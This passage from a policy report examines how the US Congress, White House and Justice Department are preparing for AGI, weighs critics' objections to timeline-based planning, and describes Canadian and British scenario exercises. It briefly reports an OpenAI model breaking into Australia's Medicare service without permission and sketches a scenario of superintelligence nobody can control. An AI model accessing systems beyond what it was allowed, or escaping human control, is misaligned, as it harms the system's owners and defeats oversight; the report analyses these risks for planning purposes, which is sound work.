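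The committee must meet at least once every three months, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part but may add a classified annex. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

### Planning without a date

Congress did not specify a year for AGI. It asked the committee to study technology across "multiple time horizons" and adversaries across "various time horizons". The committee could therefore consider AGI arriving in 2029, 2035 or 2050 separately, and find that some measures make sense for only one of those dates.

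However, Congress did not set the time horizons or ask for probabilities. The committee could comply by writing that AGI is possible in the short term, plausible in the medium term and likely in the long term. A security professional who expects AGI in 2032 and a forecaster who expects it after 2050 could both accept that sentence, so it would not help a budget official choose between their forecasts.

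The duty to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems depends less on a forecast. It requires the committee to look beyond current products, but members don't have to agree on what AGI is. However, the threshold rises every time a company releases a better model. If one came out a week before the report, a strict reader could argue that the policy no longer had to cover that model.

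Members will still need a definition of AGI for most of their other work. Congress defined only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", a regional network of companies, universities and public bodies. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that an earlier version of the NDAA defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across "most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's article on the compromise bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match people at "any task". A system that could do nine-tenths of mental work would be AGI under the earlier NDAA definition but not under IBM's.

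### What changed from S. 2604

Senator Mike Rounds, one of the four senators behind the 2024 roadmap, proposed the committee on 31 July 2025 in *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would have set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress kept the co-chairs, list of members, deadlines and public report from his bill, but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
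|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Technology | The current trajectory of technologies that "would support" AGI | The forecast trajectory, over several time horizons, of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
| Adversaries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI | Adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI |
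| Safeguards | Ethical and policy safeguards | Technical safeguards as well, including ways for people to override AI |
| Resources | Could include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Included | None |

Rounds wrote as though the Pentagon would one day adopt AGI. If the committee thought AGI was 40 years away, it would have had little to put in a strategy for adopting it. Under the final wording, it would have useful work even then, because officers need ways to override the AI they will use next year. This broader scope makes the committee closer to a no-regrets measure.

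It also lets members easily avoid AGI, the hardest subject. If they wrote 60 pages on current AI and one paragraph on AGI, it would be difficult to show that they had broken the law. A committee with AGI in its name would have found such a report harder to justify.

The change to the funding language may also matter. Rounds wanted the committee to consider purchase commitments, which are promises to buy something before it exists. The Pentagon could, for instance, promise to buy $1 billion of computing time from any company that built a sufficiently secure data centre, and the company could borrow money against that promise. Such commitments could have helped to speed up AGI development. The committee can still recommend them, but Congress no longer suggests that it consider them.

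Rounds's definition of AGI was loose because a model might have the "potential" to match people only with better software around it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same test illustrate this problem. But the definition would have given 13 people a common starting point, and the committee could adopt it now or write a better one.

### Has the committee met?

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon set up the committee by the deadline of 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues had found none by 30 June, and no meeting or finding appears to have been made public by late November. The committee may be working in private.

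In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days on the department's plans for the committee. He suggested that it focus on competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues think steady interest from even a few members of Congress would improve the committee's chances, because programmes compete fiercely for Pentagon leaders' attention.

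Even if the Pentagon met the deadline, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Four two-hour meetings would give members eight hours together to cover six duties. Congress provided no staff, so members would have to leave most of the work to people borrowed from other offices. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will send subordinates in their place, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the difficult disagreements. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to spur action on software and autonomous systems, so this one could succeed.

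Congress could have made the steering committee easier to track. A neighbouring section of the same law requires the team that assesses the Pentagon's AI models to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's own creation. If the same rule had covered the steering committee, members of Congress would have known by early May whether it existed.

The report's recommendations, if made on 31 January 2027, will also probably come too late for the fiscal 2028 budget request, which presidents normally send to Congress in early February. The committee then has another 11 months when it could help shape the next request and update its forecasts, but Congress didn't require it to produce anything in that time. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to use letters and hearings to keep the committee working.

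### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could fix some of these problems in the next NDAA. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). In November, negotiators were still working on a joint text (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

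In their July summary of the drafts, Basumallik and colleagues list provisions on AI incident reporting within the Pentagon, large-scale use of AI agents, adversaries' AI capabilities and ways to encourage competition among AI suppliers. They don't mention a specific requirement to assess China's progress towards AGI, or a budget, an extension or a definition of AGI for the steering committee. Negotiators could still add any of these.

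For now, the steering committee must assess foreign work on AGI. Section 1535 does not name China, although Basumallik and colleagues expect China to be the main subject of the assessment. The committee has to report its findings only once. A yearly assessment would be more useful, because Congress could then see whether China had moved more researchers or computing power into AGI since the previous one.

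Both drafts also cover autonomous weapons. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The Senate version is much more detailed. Such rules do not depend on when AGI arrives, since somebody has to be answerable for a weapon whether it runs on today's AI or AGI.

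### The order and accord of 29 September

Trump's order to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" may affect the definition that planners use, but it does not tell any agency to prepare for AGI. According to the text in the Hindustan Times, Trump's science adviser must draft a legal definition that reflects systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and recommend whether that definition should replace the current legal definition of AI.

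If Congress limited the new term to the most capable systems, the law might come close to defining AGI under another name. If it kept the order's present scope, the term would still cover ordinary software, and readers of the steering committee's report would have to check what it meant each time. The draft was due on 28 November, but the order does not require anyone to publish it. Shamik's *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that Trump posted that day that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory.

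Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm summary *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), each company promised to monitor its models in training and in use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would then assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the process.

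The accord fills part of a gap in Executive Order 14409, because companies should now watch for break-ins like the one at Australia's Medicare service while a model is still in training. But according to Crowell & Moring's description, the auditor reports to the company's board and has no stated duty to tell the government. A company could therefore keep its promises without promptly telling officials about a break-in.

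Companies can also break these promises without legal penalty. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord only suggests that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that contains many of the same ideas and could make some of them compulsory.

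The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could cause problems under competition law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow development. If several companies believed that AGI was close and wanted to delay it together, they might need legal protection from the government first.

### The Super Intelligence Force

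Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

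The Force comes closest to the government-wide coordination hub that the Federation of American Scientists suggested after the Capitol forum. Trump told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. His announcement did not mention the threat reports and joint exercises that the federation also wanted.

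The Force's report is due on 1 February 2027. *The Task Force Is Real* (thewhiterabbitreport, 2026), a newsletter, describes a charter obtained by Politico that allows the deadline to be extended. According to the newsletter, the topics include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for models and excessive regulation. This is a second-hand account from a little-known source, so it is only weak evidence of what the report will cover.

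Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. His intelligence post puts him in a good position to order studies of foreign AGI work. But the Force must both promote American leadership and assess the dangers, and these two jobs could conflict if a promising system failed a safety test. Jim Mitre of RAND has warned of this kind of conflict in AGI policy in general.

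Michael's Pentagon post also makes him a member of the steering committee by law, so he could encourage both groups to use the same definition of AGI and the same forecasts. Otherwise, Congress and the president might receive two reports a day apart that appear to disagree about AGI because they use different definitions.

### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, based on a memo of 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend which kinds to pursue first. It will also be the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. The memo mostly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies.

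Prosecutors can help protect AI from theft, but they usually act after someone has broken the law. For example, they could charge a spy who stole a model's weights, but they have no general power to make the company improve its security beforehand.

The new task force also takes over the work of an earlier one, which, according to *The Task Force Is Real*, was set up to challenge state AI laws. Some states now require companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. If the department overturned such laws and Congress did not replace them, federal planners would lose a source of warning signs.

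Congress may take a closer interest after the November elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate AI companies. The new Congress meets in January, so the steering committee's report will go to defence committees under new leadership.

### What these bodies can compel

| Body or document | Basis | What it can compel |
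|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Act of Congress | Nothing from companies, though its members can give orders within the Pentagon through their own posts |
| "Super Intelligence" order | Executive order | Agencies must use the new term, and the science adviser must draft a definition |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Nothing by law |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | No known power over companies, though its leaders keep the powers of their own offices |
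| Justice Department task force | Department memo | Prosecutors can enforce existing laws, but the memo creates no new duties for companies |

None of these arrangements requires a developer to tell the government how close it thinks it is to AGI. The Pentagon could get some of this information as a customer. Elsewhere in the 2026 NDAA, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI and apply them to its contractors, for instance through its purchasing rules. The steering committee could recommend a similar rule requiring contractors to report any model that crosses an agreed threshold, though companies that did not want Pentagon business could ignore it.

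### A checklist for the committee's report

The committee could meet every legal requirement and still produce a report that is of little use for planning. The table lists five things to look for in the report, with invented examples.

| What to look for | A useful answer | An unhelpful answer | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI that can run a cyber campaign against a defended network without human help, whatever it costs | AI that rivals human intelligence | No |
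| Probabilities with sources | 15% by 2029 and 45% by 2035, from a named panel, with the range of its answers | AGI is plausible in the medium term | It requires a forecast over several horizons, but no probabilities |
| Alternatives compared | The losses from waiting, modest preparation and a crash programme if AGI comes early, late or never | One recommended strategy | Only options for defending against adversaries' AI |
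| Warning signs | A test, a threshold, someone to run the test and an action that follows | A promise to monitor progress | No |
| Costs and owners | $100 million over three years, with a named official responsible | The department should invest more | It requires resource needs and measurable goals, but no named owner |

Readers should check that the committee uses the same definition of AGI throughout. If it forecasts AI that can do most office jobs and then recommends defences against AI that can break into missile systems, the forecast's probability does not apply to the recommendation.

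They can also test the advice by changing the numbers. Suppose the committee recommends building the whole $1 billion secure computing site from the earlier example at once. With $4 billion of damage at stake, that is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI during the site's useful life is above 25%. If the committee puts the chance at 30%, a small change in the forecast could reverse its advice, so it should explain why it rejected a cheaper first stage. At 70%, the forecast would have to change much more to reverse the advice.

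A single probability may hide two opposing camps, as the median did in the IST survey. The committee should publish the range of its members' estimates and explain what evidence would change each side's mind.

Some answers may be in the classified annex. The government has good reasons to keep a cyber test secret, but much less reason to hide the definition of AGI or the name of the office responsible for a measure. Members of the defence committees can check whether the annex contains the missing thresholds and, if it doesn't, ask the steering committee to supply them before its authority expires in December 2027.

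## Objections to basing policy on AGI timelines

Some people think governments should not build policy around AGI at all, and even a steering committee report that met every item on the checklist would not satisfy them. Their objections concern both facts, such as how quickly a new AI model can change the world, and priorities, such as whether Congress should deal with biased software before it prepares for a technology that does not exist yet. Better evidence could settle the dispute about speed, but Congress would still have to decide whose problems to deal with first.

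### Harm that AI already does

Five days after the senators published their roadmap in May 2024, the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They wrote that AI was already harming people in schools, workplaces, housing, banking and criminal justice, mostly those with little political power. In one example, Detroit police arrested a 25-year-old man for theft after a facial recognition system misidentified him. They listed 206 sources of evidence under 11 headings, from racial justice to climate change, and asked Congress for enforceable laws.

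The coalition objected to the whole roadmap and declined to analyse it in detail, but its argument extends to AGI. A committee that spends time on AGI has less time for software that already helps decide who gets a mortgage. EPIC complained in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* that the senators had ignored well-documented harms and so had no policies to deal with them. Spencer Overton, a law professor quoted in the shadow report, counted 28 uses of "innovation" in the roadmap and three of "bias", two of them in the appendix.

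The coalition is right that acting on these harms requires no forecast, but there is little evidence that Congress has neglected them because of AGI planning. None of the senators' nine forums was about AGI, the roadmap has one paragraph on it, and Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee no budget. The $32 billion that the coalition criticised was for AI research and development. The coalition itself mainly blames the technology industry's influence, which would remain even if officials stopped planning for AGI.

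Some measures would also help with both problems. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded to the roadmap by asking for rules that make companies show their products are safe before release. The Future of Life Institute, which worries much more about AGI, also wants developers to prove that their most advanced systems are safe. The two groups would apply the rule to different products, though. A hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants might never be advanced enough to meet the Future of Life Institute's threshold.

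Congress would therefore still have to set priorities. If a government laboratory has 40 testers and assigns all of them to cyberattacks, none will be left to check whether the hiring tool discriminates. Forecasts can help officials decide how many testers to move, but they cannot show how much unfair treatment today is worth accepting to reduce the chance of a disaster later.

### AGI as a milestone

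The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI's arrival would be an event worth planning for. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for policy. They say AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, would have no obvious test of success and no immediate effects.

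Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that useful technologies spread slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy. They call this process diffusion and expect it to give societies time to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish an AI system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which depends on what people let it do. A model that can write flawless payment instructions cannot empty a bank account unless the bank connects the model to its systems. The 2026 break-ins weaken this argument, because OpenAI's model got into Australia's Medicare service without permission. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that OpenAI had chosen to run the model without its usual safeguards.

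*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that it is illegitimate for a liberal democracy to limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it treats forecasts of AI catastrophe as such beliefs. This is an argument against requiring developers to obtain a licence, but not against paying to protect a power station. Someone who fears a catastrophe could answer that allowing dangerous models also imposes a controversial belief on people, namely that the models are safe enough. Evidence about AI will not settle which side has to justify its position.

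### Resilience and its limits

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. They group the measures into four categories and consider three of them useful whatever happens to AI:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the expertise that other measures need, for instance by hiring technical staff and requiring developers to be open about high-stakes systems;
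- preparing for particular dangers through early warnings, accident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better defences.

The fourth category includes publishing model weights, encouraging competition and having several regulators instead of one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these steps could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend taking them cautiously and being ready to change course. This is in tension with their advice to prefer policies that are at least harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong. A government that changes course can abolish a regulator, but it can't recall model weights once they are published.

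In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan, asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology (Thompson, 2026). By their account, he agreed that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but thought its unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies can sell.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* concedes that attackers do not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Slow adoption may therefore protect office workers from sudden unemployment without protecting anyone from a cyberattack.

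Slow adoption can make an attack worse, because defenders are often the slow adopters. Suppose criminals can use a new model a month after its release, while a hospital needs three years to replace the software the model can break into. If the hospital starts on the day of the release, it will be vulnerable for 35 months. Keeping the model from criminals for another six months would cut this to 29 months, while starting the replacement two years before the release would cut it to 11.

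This arithmetic supports resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan favour, but the hospital has to start preparing before the dangerous model exists. Somebody must therefore think about future capabilities, even if nobody uses the term AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has been bad at this kind of work, which needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

Kapoor and Narayanan are much more sceptical of non-proliferation, meaning policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict published weights, then paid access to models, and perhaps eventually research. They point to the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict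 encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

They did not reject every restriction. They thought voluntary testing before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare. Less than two weeks later, President Trump ordered agencies to design such a scheme. In the hospital example, a few months' delay would be worthwhile but would solve only a small part of the problem.

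### What faster progress has changed

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In November 2025 three of its authors wrote an essay with Kapoor and Narayanan in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is consistent with that prediction, but it does not refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who had said in advance that high scores would not mean AI could replace people at work.

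Another shared prediction has held up less well. The essay said that before "strong AGI", AI would mostly be a tool that could not work alone for long periods. Six months later, in their renamed newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three colleagues of "mounting evidence" that AI agents can work with little or no help for very long periods on certain tasks. They called for more independent testing but kept their view that AI will spread slowly.

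The joint essay also sets out what would prove Kapoor and Narayanan wrong. It defines strong AGI as systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, while being faster and cheaper. If someone built and deployed this within a decade, the two agree that the world would not be normal and their framework would have failed. They doubt it will happen because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience of the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up its own development first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says this loop will begin within two to ten years.

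The dispute is therefore partly about facts that officials can investigate. They could measure how much AI shortens the time an AI company needs to develop its next model, and whether the remaining delays come from computing power, human decisions or real-world experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan support early-warning systems for self-improving AI, but point out that either AGI or self-improvement could exist without the other. A policy trigger based on self-improvement would therefore make more sense to them than one based on a declaration of AGI.

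### Whether planning creates a race

A government that believes AGI will decide who dominates the world may start a race to build it. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 wanted the United States to outpace China. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is a mistake because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and secrets shared among so many people will not last. In May 2025 they estimated that leading Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind American ones.

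Like RAND's Jim Mitre, they think a country gains more by adopting AI widely than by inventing it first. In their view, America's real advantage is that its businesses have better-trained staff and have adopted more digital technology, including cloud computing. If AI takes decades to spread through an economy, a lead of a few months in inventing it matters little.

That argument is much stronger for economic competition than for war. Kapoor and Narayanan say in a footnote that they did not analyse military AI. Mitre's "wonder weapon" would need to work only once, so if such a weapon were possible, a three-month lead could matter a lot.

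Evidence about China's aims is limited. Participants in the Capitol forum doubted that AGI was China's main aim, but they were judging from public information, and a secret AGI programme might leave few public traces. They also saw signs that Chinese leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI. They told the Federation of American Scientists that rivalry between companies was driving progress, while governments mostly reacted.

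An invented example shows why the uncertainty matters. The table gives the losses to the United States, in billions of dollars, from two policies.

| US policy | China is already racing for AGI | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 30 | 50 |
| Watch China and strengthen defences | 60 | 10 |

The crash programme costs more if China is not racing, because it gives China a reason to start. With these numbers, the programme is better only if the chance that China is already racing is above 57%. At 30%, its expected loss is $44 billion, compared with $25 billion for watching and strengthening defences. An official who wrongly assumed that China was racing would choose the programme, and China's response would then appear to prove the official right.

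This makes it valuable to assess China's intentions carefully, and Congress has told the steering committee to do so. The objection is therefore a weak one against planning. A government can study foreign AI, rehearse for accidents and repair water systems without trying to build AGI. The objection is much stronger against a crash programme, especially a secret one. Both groups agree in the Asterisk essay that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and they want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities and accidents.

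The forum's participants distinguished two ways a rivalry could turn violent. Countries could fight over AI, for instance if one tried to cut off another's supply of chips. AI could also cause an accidental conflict, for instance if a military system misclassified an exercise as an attack. Abandoning the race might reduce the first danger, but reducing the second would still require rules for how armed forces use AI.

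### Forecasts from people with something to gain

Many of the best-known predictions of early AGI come from people who sell AI or campaign about it. In AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that company leaders have promised AGI within a few years, and that their companies' valuations may depend partly on those promises. Declaring AGI could also help a company win customers and attract staff, and could keep a financial bubble from bursting.

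The Friends of the Earth shadow report gives figures for the technology industry's influence on Congress. About 41% of the people at the senators' forums had ties to the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. Two campaign groups cited in the report say that Schumer, who led the roadmap, had received more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the industry.

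These figures are a good reason to open such meetings to the public and invite more independent experts, but they do not show that the forecasts are wrong or which way companies would want to skew them. A chief executive may tell investors that AGI is close and describe present-day AI as an ordinary product when opposing a new law. Others in the debate have interests too. The Future of Life Institute funded the Capitol forum and supported the IST survey, and Kapoor and Narayanan built their reputations by criticising AI hype.

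A better response is to check the claims. In May 2026 Google said a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues found in Google's own account that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not published the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so outsiders could not tell how much the agents had copied from the many simple operating systems available online. The reviewers still counted the project as evidence that agents can work for long periods.

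Officials can likewise set aside forecasts from company leaders and campaigners and look at the rest. The superforecasters' chance of about 40% by 2047 is high enough to justify cheap preparations, but not a crash programme to be ready by 2030. The objection therefore matters most for expensive measures that make sense only if AGI comes within a few years. Before paying for one, an official should know whether any forecast that supports it comes from someone who would not benefit.

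### The cost of waiting

The opposite complaint is that governments use uncertainty as an excuse to wait. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the range of dates in dispute has changed so much that the old reasons for waiting no longer hold. In 2016, she writes, it was bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050. She cites an 8,500-word post from that year defending a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036. That same year, the White House's science advisers called General AI very unlikely by 2036.

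Toner thinks both sides of that older debate were reasonable. Some people wanted to prepare for an enormously important technology that might be only 20 years away, while others thought it was much further off and that preparing was a waste of time. But today many people with "long" timelines expect it within about 20 years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

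The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is more cautious, but its answers still imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That is close to a view that took 8,500 words to defend in 2016.

Forecasts can also move later. Between April and November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors who wrote the joint essay pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years, to between 2030 and 2035. Toner's argument is a strong answer to people who dismiss AGI as science fiction, but it does not show which measures to start now. Someone with a median of 2045 might reasonably put off a five-year building project, but could not put off a treaty that might take 20 years to negotiate. They may also still see a substantial chance of AGI before 2035.

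In its response to the Senate roadmap, the Future of Life Institute gave another reason to act quickly. Regulating a technology becomes much more disruptive once people and businesses depend on it, as governments found with social media. If thousands of hospitals were using a model to plan treatment, a regulator that discovered a serious fault might hesitate to withdraw the model.

People who disagree about whether AGI matters have both complained that Congress is slow to legislate on AI. Schumer had hoped committees would use the roadmap to produce bills that could pass by the end of 2024, Lawfare reported. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the AGI debate support. Kak and Myers West had also warned that the window for legislation was closing.

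One good reason to delay some rules is that early regulation can fix categories that soon stop making sense, as Kapoor and Narayanan warn in *AI as Normal Technology*. For example, a law might treat every decision without a human in the loop as fully automated. A company that developed a better way to supervise its AI would then face the same burden as one with no supervision, so it would have less reason to invest in better supervision. This argument supports waiting to write detailed rules about how people should use AI, but not waiting to protect whistleblowers or require companies to report accidents. Those measures would also help officials write the detailed rules later.

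### What the two camps can agree on

In the Asterisk essay, writers who disagree about whether AI will transform the world within a decade agree on a long list of policies. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They support research on making AI behave as people intend, and they oppose giving today's AI independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

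Policies that restrict what companies can build or publish are harder to agree on. The table compares the Future of Life Institute's June 2024 proposals with Kapoor and Narayanan's views.

| Measure | Future of Life Institute | Kapoor and Narayanan | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Support, with power to block a release | Support audits, but oppose broad controls on releases | What should follow a bad result |
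| Licences for the most advanced models | Support | Oppose | Whether licences can keep dangerous abilities from attackers |
| Published model weights | Allow after thorough testing | Cautiously favour | Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers |
| Export controls on chips | Tighten | Consider them modest, but expect them to gain only months | How much a few months are worth |
| Regulators | One central authority for advanced AI | Several, possibly competing | Whether one body's mistake is a greater danger than gaps between several |

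Some of these disagreements are about facts. Licences would protect people only briefly if rivals could copy every new model within three months, but they would be much more useful if copying took two years. Researchers can measure how long it takes for each new model. These measurements would not end the disagreement over licences, because Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restricting people who have done no harm.

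Supporters of a state-led programme to build AGI believe that AGI is achievable soon and that being first matters enormously. Kapoor and Narayanan reject both beliefs. Someone who accepts that AGI may be close could still oppose the programme because it would leave less time for safety, so evidence of faster progress would not automatically strengthen the case for it.

The two groups behind the joint essay are trying to develop measurements that would show which of the futures they describe is coming. With such a measurement, Congress could pass the shared measures now and vote on licensing later if, for example, independent testers found that AI had halved the time needed to develop a new frontier model. Kapoor and Narayanan might still oppose licensing, but they have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong about AI if it begins to improve itself.

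## How other governments and international bodies plan for AGI

Like the United States, other governments don't know when AGI will arrive, and they plan for it in different ways. Canadian officials have worked through several possible futures. British officials do the same and also measure how quickly AI is improving. The European Union regulates models that companies have already trained. China has set target dates for using AI but not for reaching AGI.

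### Canada's scenarios

In the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), Canadian intelligence analysts called the future of AI highly uncertain and thought it likely to make unexpected leaps. The office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, then needed something more specific to prepare for.

On 26 March 2025 it held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. According to CIGI, the organisers built their scenarios from three variables: whether people could reliably control advanced AI, how many developers would lead the field (many, a few or one), and how far AI would have advanced by 2030. They described five trajectories for the third variable.

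| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but held back by a few missing abilities |
| Fast | Much more capable, and likely to pass people at everything in the following years or decades |
| Accelerating | AGI |
| Exponential | Superintelligence |

Two answers on control, three on the number of developers and five trajectories make 30 combinations, too many for one day. The organisers chose five:

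- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves but spreads through the economy.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI falls short of AGI, but one breakthrough could change that.
- **Hypercompetition:** rival companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

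The organisers did not need to predict when AGI would arrive. They note that a planner could replace 2030 with 2027 or 2035 and change only how likely each trajectory was. A hospital plan that worked in the Hyperpower scenario would be tested in much the same way for either year.

Participants found problems that a forecast would not have revealed. In one version of Hyperpower, an American company has the only superintelligence. Participants thought the main danger was nuclear war, because a rival might attack before the gap in power became too large. They also thought a mistaken belief that someone had superintelligence could cause a conflict. In the Rogue ASI discussion, some participants wanted backup systems that did not depend on computers. One compared these to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

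CIGI's main recommendation is that governments prepare for the whole range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It gives more weight to the more dangerous futures, arguing that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence that soon would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

That argument works well for cheap measures. At a 5% chance of AGI, a $10 million emergency plan is worth writing if it would prevent more than $200 million of damage when AGI arrived. A $10 billion programme would have to prevent more than $200 billion, and officials would need evidence that it could.

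The scenarios are not a basis for the 5% or any other probability. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030 because the organisers preferred extreme scenarios, which are harder to handle and which governments tend to neglect. They included controllable superintelligence, though they considered it highly unlikely on short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

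The Canadian workshop also had no scenario in which AI progress stops at AGI. The group expected AGI to be a brief stage, since a developer could run many copies at high speed and soon reach superintelligence. But if the copies were very expensive to run, or progress depended on slow laboratory experiments, the world might have AGI for years without superintelligence. The Pentagon's steering committee has to plan for that possibility, among others.

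CIGI separates no-regrets measures, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, from "necessary bets" that matter most in a particular scenario. It says governments may need to put both into effect as soon as possible because AI could advance suddenly. But some of the bets conflict. In the AI Stall scenario, a government should speed up adoption by removing regulations, while in Precarious Precipice it should work with other countries to limit adoption if machines are taking over too many decisions. Officials could draft both policies in advance, but they would still need a warning sign to know which to use. Participants asked for agreed measurements and responses for this purpose, but the workshop did not produce any.

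### Britain's scenarios and measurements

The British government made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes five possible futures and, like the Canadian workshop, does not treat them as predictions. More than 70 experts helped develop them. They began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. After removing the ones that made no sense, they voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13.

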